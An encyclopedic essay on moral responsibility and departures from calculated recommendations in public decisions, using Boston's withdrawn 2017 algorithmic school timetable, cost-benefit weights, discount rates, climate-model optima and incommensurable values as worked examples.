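# Moral responsibility and departing from quantitative recommendations in political decisions

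## The Boston school timetable and the terms of the question

Departing from a quantitative recommendation means choosing an option other than the one a calculation ranks best. Governments often face this choice because many public decisions start from a calculation. A cost-benefit analysis converts the gains and losses of a proposed road into money and compares the totals. An operations-research model describes a practical problem, such as routing buses, in equations, and a computer searches for the best solution. A machine-learning system estimates from past cases how new ones will turn out. Someone with public authority then decides whether to accept the result. Philosophers, lawyers and scholars of public administration ask who deserves blame or credit for what follows, and when an official has good reason to depart from the recommendation.

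In December 2017, Boston's school district adopted a computer-generated timetable for the city's 125 schools and dropped it sixteen days later.

### How the district arrived at its timetable

Boston's schools opened in three waves, at roughly 7:30, 8:30 and 9:30, so that one bus could serve several schools in a morning. The waves dated from 1990. That year's policy required schools to rotate through the three times every five years, but the district never enforced the rotation, according to *From School Buses to Start Times* (Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin, 2019), the designers' own account of the project. By 2017, 74% of high-school students started before 8:00, although the American Academy of Pediatrics recommends 8:30 or later for teenagers, whose body clocks keep them from falling asleep early. A third of elementary pupils got out after 4:00, and some of them walked home in the dark.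 Elementary schools in richer neighbourhoods tended to start later (the correlation between start time and household income was 0.78), and poorer high-school students were more likely than others to start before 7:30.

In 2016, the district launched a public competition for a computational solution. *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies* lists cheaper bus routes and the realignment of start times among the competition's purposes. Dimitris Bertsimas, a professor of operations research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), won with his doctoral students Arthur Delarue and Sébastien Martin. Their program's routes needed 530 buses, compared with 650 for the district's hand-drawn routes.

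Start times were harder because people wanted different things. The district's consultation, which included a survey and 17 community meetings, reached about 10,000 students, relatives and staff. Most respondents preferred a start between 8:00 and 8:30, but the MIT team calculated that each extra point of community satisfaction could require dozens more buses and tens of millions of dollars. Even families at the same school disagreed. So the district asked about broader goals and identified four, which it wanted to reach equitably: more high-school students starting after 8:00, fewer elementary pupils finishing after 4:00, priority for schools with many special-education pupils, and bus savings that could go back into classrooms.

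The team turned the aims into an *objective function*, the formula that gives each option a score, which the calculation tries to make as high (or as low) as possible. An option here is a complete timetable, with a time *t* for every school *S*, and the score is a cost to minimise:

$$C = \sum_{S} c_{S,\,t_S} \; + \; \sum_{S,S'} c_{S,\,t_S,\,S',\,t_{S'}}$$

The first sum attaches a cost to each school's own time. For instance, an elementary school that finishes after 4:00 might add a cost proportional to its number of pupils. The second sum attaches a cost to pairs of schools, because a bus can serve one school after another only if there is enough time between them to make the trip. Each aim has its own set of costs, and the final objective function is a weighted average of them all. A *weight* is the number that sets how much one aim counts against another. The designers describe the weights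 as expressing policy makers' priorities, and changing the weights can change which timetable comes out best.

A *constraint* is a condition that every acceptable option must meet, whatever its score. Boston imposed one to keep large neighbouring high schools from letting out at the same time, because the crowds could make nearby transit stops unsafe.

*Let's Have a Conversation* (Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin, 2026) gives a small example with all of these parts. A school principal wants a timetable for ten schools with three possible start times. The principal would like to spread students across the morning and keep the average change from present start times small, gives the first aim twice the weight of the second, and insists that one middle school must not open at 7:50. Ten schools with three start times already allow 59,049 timetables. For Boston, the district's chief of operations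 put the number at 1.8 octodecillion, which has 58 digits.

The *calculated optimum* is the option with the best score under the chosen objective function, constraints and data. Boston's timetable fits this definition only approximately. No computer can check 1.8 octodecillion timetables, so the program started with a set of times, picked a few schools at random, found the best times for those schools while holding the rest fixed, and repeated this until nothing improved. On artificial test data, several runs of the procedure came close to the true best. That is a respectable result, but not the "mathematically proven best case scenario" that Campus Safety's *Boston Public Schools to Change Start Times in 2018* described.

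The team explored tens of thousands of trade-offs for the district, which settled on a scenario labelled "Optimal". It would have cut the share of high-school students starting before 8:00 from 74% to 6%, and the share of elementary pupils finishing after 4:00 from 33% to 15%. The designers estimated that up to $18 million could go back into classrooms. Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, reports in The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* that white students were the only group in which a plurality (39%) had the popular slot between 8:00 and 9:00 under the old times, while about 54% of every major group would have had it under the plan. The plan required new times for 84% of the district's schools.

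### The vote and the withdrawal

A *recommendation* is the calculated optimum as presented to a person or body with the authority to decide. In Boston that body was the School Committee, whose members the mayor appoints. On Wednesday 6 December 2017 it voted unanimously for a policy that all future timetables should optimise the district's stated criteria, rather than for a particular timetable. Members of the MIT team were due to work through the night to get the schedules ready, according to *Many Boston high-school students will get to sleep in a bit later* (adamg, 2017), a post on a local news site. The school-by-school details came out on Thursday (Boston 25 News, 2017), so the committee had committed the city to a formula before any family could look up what it meant for its own school.

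Families looked up the new timetable. Seventeen schools, most of them for younger children, would open at least two hours earlier, and five would open at least two hours later. One elementary school in Roxbury would finish at 1:55 instead of 4:10. The hardest case in WBUR's *After BPS Reschedules School Start Times By Computer, Parents Push Back* (2017) was the Henderson School, which teaches children with serious medical needs alongside other children. The plan moved its start time from 8:30 to 7:15. Roy Karp's three-year-old daughter, a pupil there, took her breakfast slowly overnight through a feeding tube, and the family needed almost two hours to get out of the house.

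The district had promised exceptions for schools with many medically fragile pupils, and priority for special education was one of its four aims. The Henderson's case shows why it matters whether a model treats such a promise as a weight or a constraint. A large enough gain on other aims can outweigh a weighted aim. If the district had written its promise as a constraint, such as a rule that no school of this kind opens before 8:00, no saving on buses could have produced a 7:15 start.

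An online petition gathered nearly 9,000 signatures, and hundreds of parents packed the committee's next meeting. Much of the complaint was about the cost of childcare, because a five-year-old who leaves school at 1:55 needs somebody to look after them. The Boston branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, wrote that parents of colour more often held low-paid jobs with inflexible hours and would struggle to be free by early afternoon or to pay for care. Boston.com's *5 questions about Boston's plan to change school start times, answered* (2017) also reports that Michelle Wu, the City Council president, said no school should face a change of more than an hour from one year to the next and threatened to vote against the school budget. Her demand was a constraint on the size of the change a family would have to absorb, which was not part of any of the four main aims.

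On 15 December the superintendent, Tommy Chang, called the policy sound but promised to rethink the schedules. A week later he shelved them, writing to families that the shifts had "caused a more significant disruption to family schedules than we intended", as the public broadcaster WGBH reported.

That was a *departure*, a decision that differs from the recommendation. The city kept its existing times, which did worse on the district's main aims, rather than moving to the timetable with the second-best score. If the district had instead changed the weights, run the program again and adopted the new result, it would have revised its recommendation and then followed it. Bertsimas and colleagues describe the decision in roughly those terms, as a delay that would give the district time to adjust weights and constraints. Chang's letter only partly supports this account, since it ruled out changes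 for the coming year and left later ones as something the district would consider.

Some months earlier, the same district had departed less dramatically from a routing solution that needed 120 fewer buses. It took only 50 off the road because it wanted a smooth transition. It saved about $5 million that year, while the full reduction might have saved $10 million to $15 million.

The timetable had worse consequences for more people. Chang resigned six months after the withdrawal, partly because of the plan's failure, according to Scharfenberg's 2018 Boston Globe report, *Computers Can Solve Your Problem. You May Not Like The Answer*.

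### Whose standard it was

The designers conclude their paper by saying that an algorithm of this kind lets leaders decide by "an objective standard agreed upon by the community" and frees them from the whims of special interest groups. Kade Crockford of the American Civil Liberties Union of Massachusetts and Joi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, took the opposite view in the Boston Globe on the day of the withdrawal. In an opinion piece headlined "Don't blame the algorithm for doing what Boston school officials asked", they argued that critics should go after the city's political process, which had prescribed how to balance the various interests. At least one protester had already correctly described the algorithm as the officials' own. "Your algorithm does not value our kids," a parent told the school committee, according to the Boston Herald's *School committee members call for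 board to 'revisit' bell times* (2017).

The word "objective" is partly justified, since anyone can count how many students start before 8:00. A single formula for the whole city also makes it harder for well-connected schools to lobby for better slots, as the designers feared they would under piecemeal change. But Boston's standard still contained choices. Goodman's *Defining Equity in Algorithmic Change* examines what "equitable" was supposed to mean. A district could distribute the unpopular early starts equally among demographic groups, distribute the disruption equally, or take into account that some families need a particular time more than others do. Boston's model narrowed the gap in start times between white and minority students. The district conceded in its equity statement that change might be especially hard on lower-income families, so its officials knew that the other readings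 existed.

"Agreed upon by the community" is the weaker half of the claim. Residents had endorsed aims so general that nobody could see what they stood to lose. Goodman points out that the consultation never explained how the shifts would affect particular children's days, and that families could not try out the model. Survey response rates were also lower at schools with more disadvantaged students.

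Some recent evidence suggests that this kind of agreement is hard to get in advance. Drossman and colleagues had language models play parents, principals and administrators with fixed preferences, each negotiating a ten-school timetable with another language model that could build schedules. The simulated stakeholders ended up with the timetable that suited them best in 65% of conversations, but in only 17% of single exchanges, even when they tried to say everything relevant at the start. The study didn't involve real Boston parents, and satisfying one stakeholder at a time is easier than satisfying a city. Still, if a fixed preference is that hard to convey in a single exchange, a survey about broad goals was unlikely to reveal who would refuse a 7:15 start. Martin, who helped to build the Boston model, and his co-authors now attribute the attempt's failure to stakeholders feeling excluded.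 In San Francisco, he and Delarue later gave school staff tools for exploring timetables themselves.

Ito, who co-wrote the opinion piece, also had second thoughts. *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI* (2018) describes a meeting at which the MIT team showed him a photograph of the protesters. Nearly all were white, in a district where white families make up about 15% of the school population. He came to believe that the plan was better on the whole than what it would have replaced, and that most people would have agreed had they understood its aims. The photograph is weaker evidence than he takes it to be, because the NAACP and a lawyers' civil rights committee opposed the plan on behalf of lower-income households who were not in the picture. His change of mind also concerns the quality of the plan, not who set its terms. The critics and the designers never really disagreed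 about the latter, since both attributed the priorities to policy makers.

### Blame, answerability and the right to decide

Arguments about the Boston timetable tend to conflate moral responsibility, accountability and legitimacy. People are *morally responsible* for an act or its results when it is fitting to praise or blame them for it. They are *accountable* when they must explain and justify their conduct to a body that can judge it and impose consequences. A body is *legitimate* when it has the moral standing to make decisions that bind others.

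Any of these can be present without the others. Suppose the City Council had summoned Chang to explain why the district never rotated start times as the 1990 policy required. He would have been accountable, and a bad answer might have had consequences for him, but he would not have been to blame, because the neglect began decades earlier under other people. Now suppose an analyst had noticed that the model conflicted with the promise to schools like the Henderson and had kept quiet. The analyst would deserve blame, but no parent could have called that person to a hearing. Legitimacy is also separate from the quality of a decision. A bus company would have no right to impose a timetable on anyone, even one better than the district's, and a body that has the right to decide can still decide badly.

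*Not So Apolitical, After All* (Education Next, 2019) quotes a founder of one parents' group as saying that the Boston School Committee did not appear to be accountable to students and families. The committee was accountable to the mayor, who appointed it. But for anyone who thinks the right to change families' schedules must come from those families' votes, her complaint also calls the committee's legitimacy into question. A year after the timetable was withdrawn, the City Council held a hearing on whether Boston should elect its committee.

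### How much the district handed over

It also matters how much power the program had. A public body can use an optimising system in three ways. Where *the system advises*, its output has no effect until an authorised person adopts it. Where *the system decides unless someone objects*, the output takes effect by default, and a person usually has a limited time to stop it. Where *the system decides*, the output takes effect without anyone reviewing the individual case. Drossman and colleagues write that ride-sharing and warehouse operations come close to full automation, but that even there teams of people first had to work out what to optimise.

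The practical difference between advice and a decision that stands unless stopped is what happens when officials do nothing. A distracted or timid official leaves things as they are if the system only advises, but lets its output through if that output stands by default.

Boston's system was formally advisory. District staff picked the scenario, the committee voted and the superintendent withdrew the plan, so people made the final call, as the Boston Globe reported. The policy of 6 December gave the algorithm a larger role by requiring the district to optimise the same criteria in every future timetable, and the designers welcomed it as a step towards "algorithmic bell time selection". For parents, however, the published times already stood unless somebody stopped them, and a single school had no means of doing so. A Henderson parent who wanted 8:30 back had to get the whole city's timetable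 withdrawn. WBUR noted that the district suggested coping through after-school programmes, explanatory letters to employers and transfers to another school, but did not suggest rerunning the computer for one school.

The first of two remaining questions is who decided. Thousands of residents supplied the aims, three researchers gave those aims a mathematical form, district staff chose the scenario, the committee turned the criteria into policy with no public timetable to consult, and Chang signed the letters. Ito holds that it was the mayor and the city who gave in. If the Henderson's 7:15 start was a wrong, it is not obvious which of these people committed it, or whether any of them contributed enough to it to deserve the blame.

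The other question is whether the city was right to withdraw the plan. It gave up a more even distribution of start times, up to $15 million in savings by Goodman's figure, and a well-supported benefit to teenagers. Education Next reports a study by Jennifer Heissel and Samuel Norris of students who gained an hour of daylight before school by moving across the time-zone line in the Florida Panhandle. Test scores rose noticeably, but only among students who had gone through puberty. However, the plan gave families nine months' notice of a two-hour shift, and many of them were among the least able to rearrange work and pay for care. The city could also have revised the plan. Goodman suggests that a new run with more weight on stability might have won more support, though the result would have been somewhat less equitable. But Chang had promised final schedules by the middle of January, and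 registration for the next school year opened on January 3.

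## How value judgements enter the calculation

Boston's weights plainly expressed priorities, but before setting any weights, someone has to choose which options to compare, which consequences to count and which limits every option must stay within. Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum (2023) examine these choices in *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments*. They accept that every model requires such choices, but worry that an optimised decision looks objective and complete, so the people relying on it may not ask whether it left out something that mattered.

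### Which options and effects count

An analyst has to specify what the decision-maker controls before comparing options. In an example from Laufer and colleagues, a model for setting a regulatory fine may reduce the decision to the dollar amount. Real fines come out of a bureaucratic process with many participants, and an analyst who uses this model takes for granted who should set them. Analysts can also go wrong by splitting a decision up. A transit authority might decide how many lanes to reserve for carpools, then hold that number fixed while it calculates the best toll. But the toll affects how many people drive, and therefore how useful the reserved lanes are, so the two answers may work badly together.

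The British government has recently accepted a criticism of this kind. Officials following the *Green Book*, the Treasury's manual for appraising public spending, assessed housing and transport schemes in the same area separately. This often missed or undervalued what the projects could achieve together, according to the government's October 2026 announcement *PM puts communities first in government investment rules shake up*. An official review had already found that appraisals put too little emphasis on the needs of particular places, as HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025 one year on* records.

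Leaving an effect out of a model gives it a weight of zero. A shirt maker that minimises the cost of its cloth may switch to a factory with dangerous working conditions, and nobody can tell from the equations whether the analyst didn't know about the conditions or chose not to mention them. Laufer and colleagues would call the first careless and the second malicious, so assigning blame for an omission requires evidence about the people who built the model as well as the model.

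C. West Churchman and Russell Ackoff, who trained as philosophers and worked in operations research, had raised similar objections decades earlier. With Leonard Arnoff, they wrote one of the field's first textbooks. In "Wicked Problems" (1967), an editorial in *Management Science*, Churchman took up the planner Horst Rittel's term for social problems that nobody can formulate clearly and that involve many parties with conflicting values. He wrote that operations researchers tended to solve the part they could and leave the rest to others. He considered this morally wrong because the client could easily come to believe that the whole problem was under control.

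In *The Future of Operational Research Is Past* (1979), Ackoff argued that managers face "messes" of interacting problems, and that the best solution to a model is the best solution to the real situation only if the model represents that situation perfectly. He also rejected the idea that the analyst is neutral. He saw objectivity as something a community achieves through open argument among people with different values, so he thought those affected by a decision should help design it.

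Churchman's standard is too demanding if taken literally, since no analyst can take on all of housing or transport policy at once. But analysts should still meet a more modest version of it by telling the client which part of the problem they have solved. Ackoff's remedy requires more than a survey about general aims, such as Boston's.

### Whose gains and losses count

The choice of whom to count can change a figure several times over. The *social cost of carbon* is the money value of the harm that one more tonne of carbon dioxide does. Under President Obama, American federal agencies counted harm anywhere in the world. The first Trump administration counted only harm inside the United States, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found in 2020 that the new estimates were about seven times lower than the old ones. The Biden administration went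 back to worldwide harm. In January 2025, at the start of his second term, Trump disbanded the group that produced the federal estimates and told the Environmental Protection Agency to consider dropping the figure from regulatory decisions.

Analysts also have to decide whether a pound is worth the same to everybody. A simple cost-benefit analysis assumes that it is. The Green Book allows analysts to use welfare weights, which count gains to poorer people for more:

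$$w = \left(\frac{\text{reference income}}{\text{person's income}}\right)^{\epsilon}$$

If ε is zero, everyone's pound counts equally, and a higher ε favours the poor more strongly. In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent report for the Treasury, the economists Freeman and Groom (2026) recommend lowering ε from 1.3 to 1.25. A pound to someone with half the reference income would then count about 2.4 times as much as a pound to someone with the reference income. They also found that officials use the weights inconsistently, so the choice between zero and 1.3 can depend on who writes the appraisal.

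When a public body hands out something scarce, it can serve groups in order of priority or reserve a share for each. Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, compare the two methods mathematically. Suppose a city has 100 housing places for 80 people in high need and 120 in lower need. If it ranks the groups, all 80 people in high need get a place, and the others each have about a 17% chance of getting one of the remaining 20. If it instead reserves 60 places for the high-need group and 40 for the other, the chances are 75% for people in high need and about 33% for those in lower need.

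If the supply falls to 40 places, ranking gives the high-need group a 50% chance and the other group none. Fixed shares give them 30% and 13%, so the high-need group's chance is still two and a quarter times the other's. Moon and Guha show that under ranking, the relative gap between demographic groups can grow without limit as resources shrink, even when nobody discriminates within a category. Even a perfectly accurate measure of need wouldn't settle which method the city should use. Ranking concentrates help on the people who need it most, and someone who thinks this is the programme's only purpose will not be troubled by the gap.

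### The price of a death avoided

An objective function that combines several aims is often a *weighted sum*:

$$\text{Score}(x) = \sum_i w_i f_i(x)$$

Here *x* is an option, *f<sub>i</sub>(x)* measures how well it does on aim *i*, and *w<sub>i</sub>* is the weight on that aim. If one aim is measured in pounds and has a weight of one, the weight on any other aim is a price in pounds per unit of that aim.

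In an invented example, road plan A brings benefits worth £300 million and avoids 10 deaths, plan B brings £220 million and avoids 40, and plan C brings £100 million and avoids 60. Each plan's score is its money benefit plus the number of deaths avoided times a price, *p*. Moving from A to B gives up £80 million in benefits and avoids 30 more deaths, or about £2.7 million per death. Moving from B to C gives up a further £120 million and avoids 20 more, or £6 million per death. A therefore scores highest if *p* is below about £2.7 million, B if it is between £2.7 million and £6 million, and C if it is above £6 million. Engineers could agree about every consequence of the three plans and still be unable to recommend one without a judgement about *p*.

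Governments put a price on preventing a death mainly by looking at what people will pay to reduce small risks. If each of 100,000 people would pay £20 to cut their own risk of dying by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay £2 million for a measure that would prevent one death on average. Economists call this figure the *value of a statistical life*. It is not the amount anyone would pay to rescue a known person, or accept in return for dying.

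Britain's Department for Transport has recently valued preventing one death at a little over £2 million. The US Department of Transportation used $13.7 million for 2024, or roughly £10 million. On the same facts, a British analyst would therefore recommend plan A and an American one plan C. The figures differ partly because the British one is based on surveys and the American one on the extra pay that workers get for dangerous jobs. Both departments also make an ethical choice by applying one national figure to everyone, although richer people will generally pay more for safety.

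Now add plan D, which brings £160 million and avoids 48 deaths.

| Plan | Money benefit | Deaths avoided | Score at £2m per death | Score at £4m | Score at £7m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | £300m | 10 | **£320m** | £340m | £370m |
| B | £220m | 40 | £300m | **£380m** | £500m |
| C | £100m | 60 | £220m | £340m | **£520m** |
| D | £160m | 48 | £256m | £352m | £496m |

D avoids more deaths than A or B and brings in more money than C, so no other plan beats it on both counts. Economists call an option *efficient* if no alternative does better on one aim without doing worse on another, and all four plans qualify. Yet D never scores highest, whatever the price *p*, because it scores higher than B only if *p* is above £7.5 million and higher than C only if *p* is below £5 million.

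On a graph with money on one axis and deaths avoided on the other, D lies just inside the straight line that joins B to C. The point on that line with 48 deaths avoided has a money benefit of £172 million, £12 million more than D. That point corresponds to six-tenths of B plus four-tenths of C. Nobody can build that mixture, but D still can't have the highest weighted sum, because only plans on the outer edge of the graph can.

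A minister may have a coherent reason to prefer D. With a fixed price, the value of an extra pound or an extra death avoided doesn't depend on how many there already are. She may instead want at least £150 million, perhaps because the region badly needs it, and at least 45 deaths avoided. If she adds these two requirements as constraints, only D meets both.

Constraints have drawbacks too, because they give no reason to prefer one acceptable option to another. If the government maximises money on condition that the plan avoids at least 40 deaths, it gets B, which avoids exactly 40. If it maximises deaths avoided on condition that the plan brings in at least £100 million, it gets C, which brings in exactly £100 million. Laufer and colleagues point out that solutions tend to "bump up against" constraints. For example, a developer who must include some rent-stabilised flats in a tower will include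 the smallest number allowed.

The same thing can happen to a whole public service. In another of their examples, a city can let private companies run its transport for profit on condition that they serve poor neighbourhoods to an agreed level, or it can have a public agency provide as much access as a budget allows. Both arrangements include access and financial discipline, but a company has no reason to exceed the agreed level, while the agency keeps extending access until it has spent its budget. This doesn't mean that every important value belongs in the objective, because a car maker that maximised only safety would keep the car parked.

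### The price of waiting

Public projects often cost money now and bring benefits decades later. To compare the two, analysts *discount*, which means that they reduce a later amount to its *present value*:

$$PV = \frac{\text{net benefit in year } t}{(1+r)^t}$$

The discount rate *r* has a large effect over long periods. A benefit of £100 million in 50 years is worth about £18 million today at 3.5%, and about £48 million at 1.5%.

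Until 2026 the British rate for most projects started at 3.5%, which the Treasury built up from four numbers:

$$r = \delta + \mu g + L = 0.5\% + (1 \times 2\%) + 1\% = 3.5\%$$

The term δ makes a person's wellbeing count for less solely because it comes later. The expected yearly growth in consumption per person is *g*, and μ measures how quickly an extra pound loses value as people get richer. If our grandchildren will be better off than we are, a pound does less for them. *L* is an allowance for risk, including catastrophe. Of these, *g* is a forecast, while δ is largely an ethical judgement. Economists can estimate μ from how people behave, but applying the estimate across generations takes a further judgement.

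According to HM Treasury, the discount rate fell to 3.0% from year 31 and to 2.5% after year 75, and since 2018 calculations have stopped at 125 years, so later effects have no weight. The cut-off makes less difference than it seems to, because £100 million in year 125 was already discounted to under £3 million.

Freeman and Groom delivered their review in June 2026. They found the 2% growth figure out of date, since it reflected the years from 1949 to 1999, and recommended 1.5% instead. They raised μ to 1.25, kept δ at 0.5% and subtracted 0.5 percentage points for the possibility of rare economic disasters, which gave a rate of 1.875%. They warned against taking the formula too literally, compared its result with government bond yields, a survey and foreign practice, and settled on 2%. They then added 1 percentage point for risk, because most projects pay off best when society is already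 doing well, bringing the total to 3%.

The reviewers proposed a discount rate starting at 1.5% for what they call social insurance, such as pandemic preparation, which is most valuable when everything else is going badly. Like the ordinary rate, it would fall after 30 years. Under these schedules, a benefit of £100 million in 50 years is worth about £25 million today in an ordinary project and £52 million in an insurance project, compared with £20 million under the old rules. Departments will have a strong incentive to describe their projects as insurance, which may be why the reviewers want the Treasury to approve each case.

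The government cut the headline rate to 3%. According to the University of York (2026), where Freeman works, ministers accepted 15 of the 23 recommendations in full and five in part, and will review the rate every five years. Parashuraman reported for Reuters in September that the Treasury wanted transport, housing and social infrastructure to get a "fairer hearing". That is a political aim, whereas the review's case for a lower rate was mainly that growth had slowed and disasters deserved more attention.

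Discount rates alone can mislead, because analysts can express the same judgement in the values they discount. The Treasury discounted health benefits at a special rate of 1.5%. Freeman and Groom recommended using the standard 3.5% instead, which on its own would give future patients less weight. But they said that if the price of health also rose by 2% a year, present values would barely change under the rules then in force. This is because growth of 2% discounted at 3.5% comes to nearly the same as no growth discounted at 1.5%.

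The reviewers' advice to stop testing how a result changes with the rate is more questionable. For very long projects, the old guidance had analysts repeat the calculation with δ at zero. The reviewers want a single present value to express the Treasury's best view of social welfare, with undiscounted costs and benefits set out over time so that people can discuss fairness between generations separately. That would give ministers a clearer picture of who gains and when, but they would no longer learn directly whether the recommendation depends on δ.

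In 2023 the White House budget office cut its main discount rate to 2%, but in January 2025 Trump ordered a return to its 2003 guidance, which uses 3% and 7%. A benefit of $100 million in 50 years is worth $37 million today at 2%, $23 million at 3% and about $3 million at 7%.

### How much warming is optimal

William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, built DICE, the best-known model for weighing the costs of climate change against the costs of preventing it. DICE estimates the warming caused by a given path of emissions and the economic damage caused by that warming. It then finds the path of emission cuts that gives the highest discounted welfare. In *A Question of Balance* (2008), Nordhaus reported that warming on that path would reach about 2.6°C by 2100 and continue to rise afterwards.

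The *Stern Review* (2006), which the economist Nicholas Stern led for the British government, called for much faster cuts. Stern used a different model and recommended a range for greenhouse gases in the atmosphere rather than an optimal temperature. He and Nordhaus disagreed most sharply about discounting. Stern set δ at 0.1% because he held that a person's date of birth has no moral importance and that only the small chance of human extinction justifies giving future welfare less weight. Nordhaus used 1.5%, along with a higher μ. He argued that the rate should match the returns people get on their savings, since a government that accepts less from climate policy could do more for future people by investing elsewhere. Stern replied that markets reflect the choices of people alive now, in which future generations have no say.

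Nordhaus also ran DICE with Stern's discounting, changing nothing else, and optimal warming in 2100 fell to about 1.5°C. In a separate run he kept δ low but raised μ until the model matched market returns, and the result was close to his original one. Stern's conclusion therefore depends on two ethical judgements: that later lives count as much as present ones (a low δ), and that an extra pound is worth only moderately less to the rich than to the poor (a low μ).

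Later versions have moved the optimum in both directions. By 2018, when Nordhaus won the Nobel prize, his updated model put it at about 3.5°C in 2100. *Climate Economics Support for the UN Climate Targets* (2020), by Hänsel, Freeman, Groom and others, revised the same model's climate science and damage estimates and ran it with the discounting views of a range of experts. About three-quarters of those views led to an optimum consistent with the international limit of 2°C, and a third to one consistent with 1.5°C. Lint Barrage and Nordhaus lowered the official model's optimum to about 2.7°C in DICE-2023 (2024), partly because they now expected more damage from a given amount of warming.

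Timothy Neal, Ben Newell and Andy Pitman found an optimum of about 1.7°C in *Reconsidering the Macroeconomic Damages of Severe Warming* (2025). Earlier studies had mostly estimated how a country's economy responds to its own weather. Neal and his colleagues added the effect of weather in the rest of the world, which can reach a country through trade. This raised the average projected loss by 2100 under very high emissions from 11% of world output to 40%. Such estimates are still fragile. In December 2025 *Nature* retracted a prominent study of climate damage by Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz after critics showed that faulty data from Uzbekistan had strongly affected its results.

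In Nordhaus's comparison, changing the discounting alone lowered the optimum by about a degree, and Neal and colleagues lowered it by about as much by using a different damage estimate. A politician can reject an optimum because she disagrees with the choice of δ without claiming to know more climate science than the modellers, but she needs evidence to reject it because the damage estimate is too low or too high.

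### The case for writing the values down

Officials still make these judgements when they put the calculation aside. A minister who picks plan B over plan A by instinct has given up £80 million to avoid 30 deaths. If she never works out that this comes to about £2.7 million per death avoided, nobody can ask her why she accepts that price here but refuses a lower one in a hospital.

In *New Foundations of Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2006), the legal scholars Matthew Adler and Eric Posner defend cost-benefit analysis by comparing it with the alternatives. They treat it as a rough procedure for finding out which projects make people better off overall. They don't claim that money measures moral worth, or that the option with the highest net benefit is always right. On this view, an error in the procedure is a reason to abandon it only if officials have another procedure that would do better. The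 realistic alternative is the judgement of an overworked agency with its own agenda and under pressure from lobbyists, rather than the wise and impartial judgement that critics often use as the comparison.

Posner argues in *Controlling Agencies with Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2001) that an agency can pursue its own aims because it knows far more about its subject than the president, Congress or the courts do. If it must report costs and benefits in a common unit, outsiders can more easily see when it is doing so.

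Cass Sunstein is a legal scholar who ran the White House's regulatory review office under Obama. In *The Cost-Benefit Revolution* (2018) and earlier work, he argues that people worry too much about vivid recent dangers and too little about less noticeable ones, and that they overlook the side effects of popular measures. Interest groups can exploit both habits. Having to estimate the consequences makes officials look at what a measure would actually do.

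In *The Opportunity Costs of Haphazard Social Investments in Life-Saving* (1996), Tammy Tengs and John Graham compared 185 American life-saving measures and calculated that spending the same money on the most cost-effective ones could save about 60,000 more lives a year. Frank Ackerman and Lisa Heinzerling, critics of cost-benefit analysis, objected that the government had never adopted many of these measures. Their objection undermines the figure as an estimate of actual waste, but officials who never compare the costs of different safety measures can still easily save fewer lives than their budgets allow.

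An episode from 2003 more directly supports the claim that putting a number on a value judgement exposes it to criticism. In an alternative analysis of an air-pollution bill, the Environmental Protection Agency valued the lives of people over 70 at 37% less than those of younger people. Older Americans and their advocates attacked the "senior death discount", and the agency abandoned it. If officials had quietly given less weight to old people's deaths without using a number, the protesters would have had nothing to attack.

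But the argument works only for values that somebody can see. If analysts leave out an effect, there is no number to dispute, and a published weight helps little if the people affected can't work out what it will do to them, as Boston's families could not. Some people also deny that a death avoided should have a price. For aims that do have a price, analysts can report the prices at which their recommendation would change, and list efficient options, such as plan D, that they would not recommend whatever price they used. The minister would then have to say how much money she would give up to avoid a death, or why she wants D.

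## Values that one scale does not rank

A minister who cannot say what price she puts on avoiding a death may not have worked it out, but some philosophers think there may be no single correct price. On their view, two options can be good in such different ways that neither is better than the other, but they are not equally good either. Such options are *incommensurable*. A weighted sum cannot represent them because it gives each option a single score, so either one option scores higher or the two tie.

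### The small-improvement argument

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz imagines a person who could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. But if they were equally good, a slightly better legal career, perhaps with a little more pay, would have to be better than the musical one, and that seems wrong too. Andersson and Hsieh (2025) set out the general form of this argument in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*. It compares A with B, and then with B a slightly improved version of A, called A+. With one unstated step added, it runs:

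1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. If A and B were equally good, anything better than A would also be better than B.
5. So A and B are not equally good, and neither is better than the other.

Suppose the minister thinks this way about road plans B and C from the earlier example, in which C avoids 20 more deaths than B but brings £120 million less. Engineers then find another £5 million of benefits in plan B, and she still doesn't think it better than C. No fixed price per death avoided can express her view, because the original plans tie only at £6 million, and at that price the extra £5 million puts B ahead.

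One objection is that "better than" may only be vague. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs would not settle the matter. Nicolas Espinoza argues in *The small improvement argument* (2008) that the argument cannot show whether options are incomparable or their ranking is indeterminate in this way. John Broome goes further and claims that vagueness rules out incommensurability, but other philosophers have found many counterexamples to a principle he relies on. Another possibility is that one option is better and the chooser doesn't know it. More research might then help, but the minister already has every fact about her two plans, so she would have to be ignorant of something moral.

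Raz concluded that the two careers are incomparable. The person has good reasons for each but no stronger reasons for either, and she may choose whichever she likes. Ruth Chang, in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), replies that this assumes two things can compare only as better, worse or equally good. She argues for a fourth relation, *parity*. On her view, Mozart and Michelangelo are on a par in creativity, because neither was more creative and their fields are too different for them to be exactly equal, yet we can still compare them.

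Chang argues that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable in creativity by imagining a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the last. The series starts with Michelangelo and ends with someone clearly less creative than Mozart, and therefore comparable with him. One small improvement in a single respect should not make a comparable pair incomparable, so everyone in the series, including Michelangelo, is comparable with Mozart. The weak point is the appeal to small steps, since similar reasoning would show that pulling out a man's hairs one at a time never makes him bald.

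### What the calculation can return

An analyst can allow for incommensurability by using a range of prices. Suppose the minister and her advisers agree that anything below £4 million or above £8 million per death would be unreasonable, but cannot narrow the range further. They could then rank one plan above another only if it scores higher at every price in the range. Plan A drops out because B scores higher at every price. Plans B, C and D stay on the shortlist because each beats each of the others at some price.

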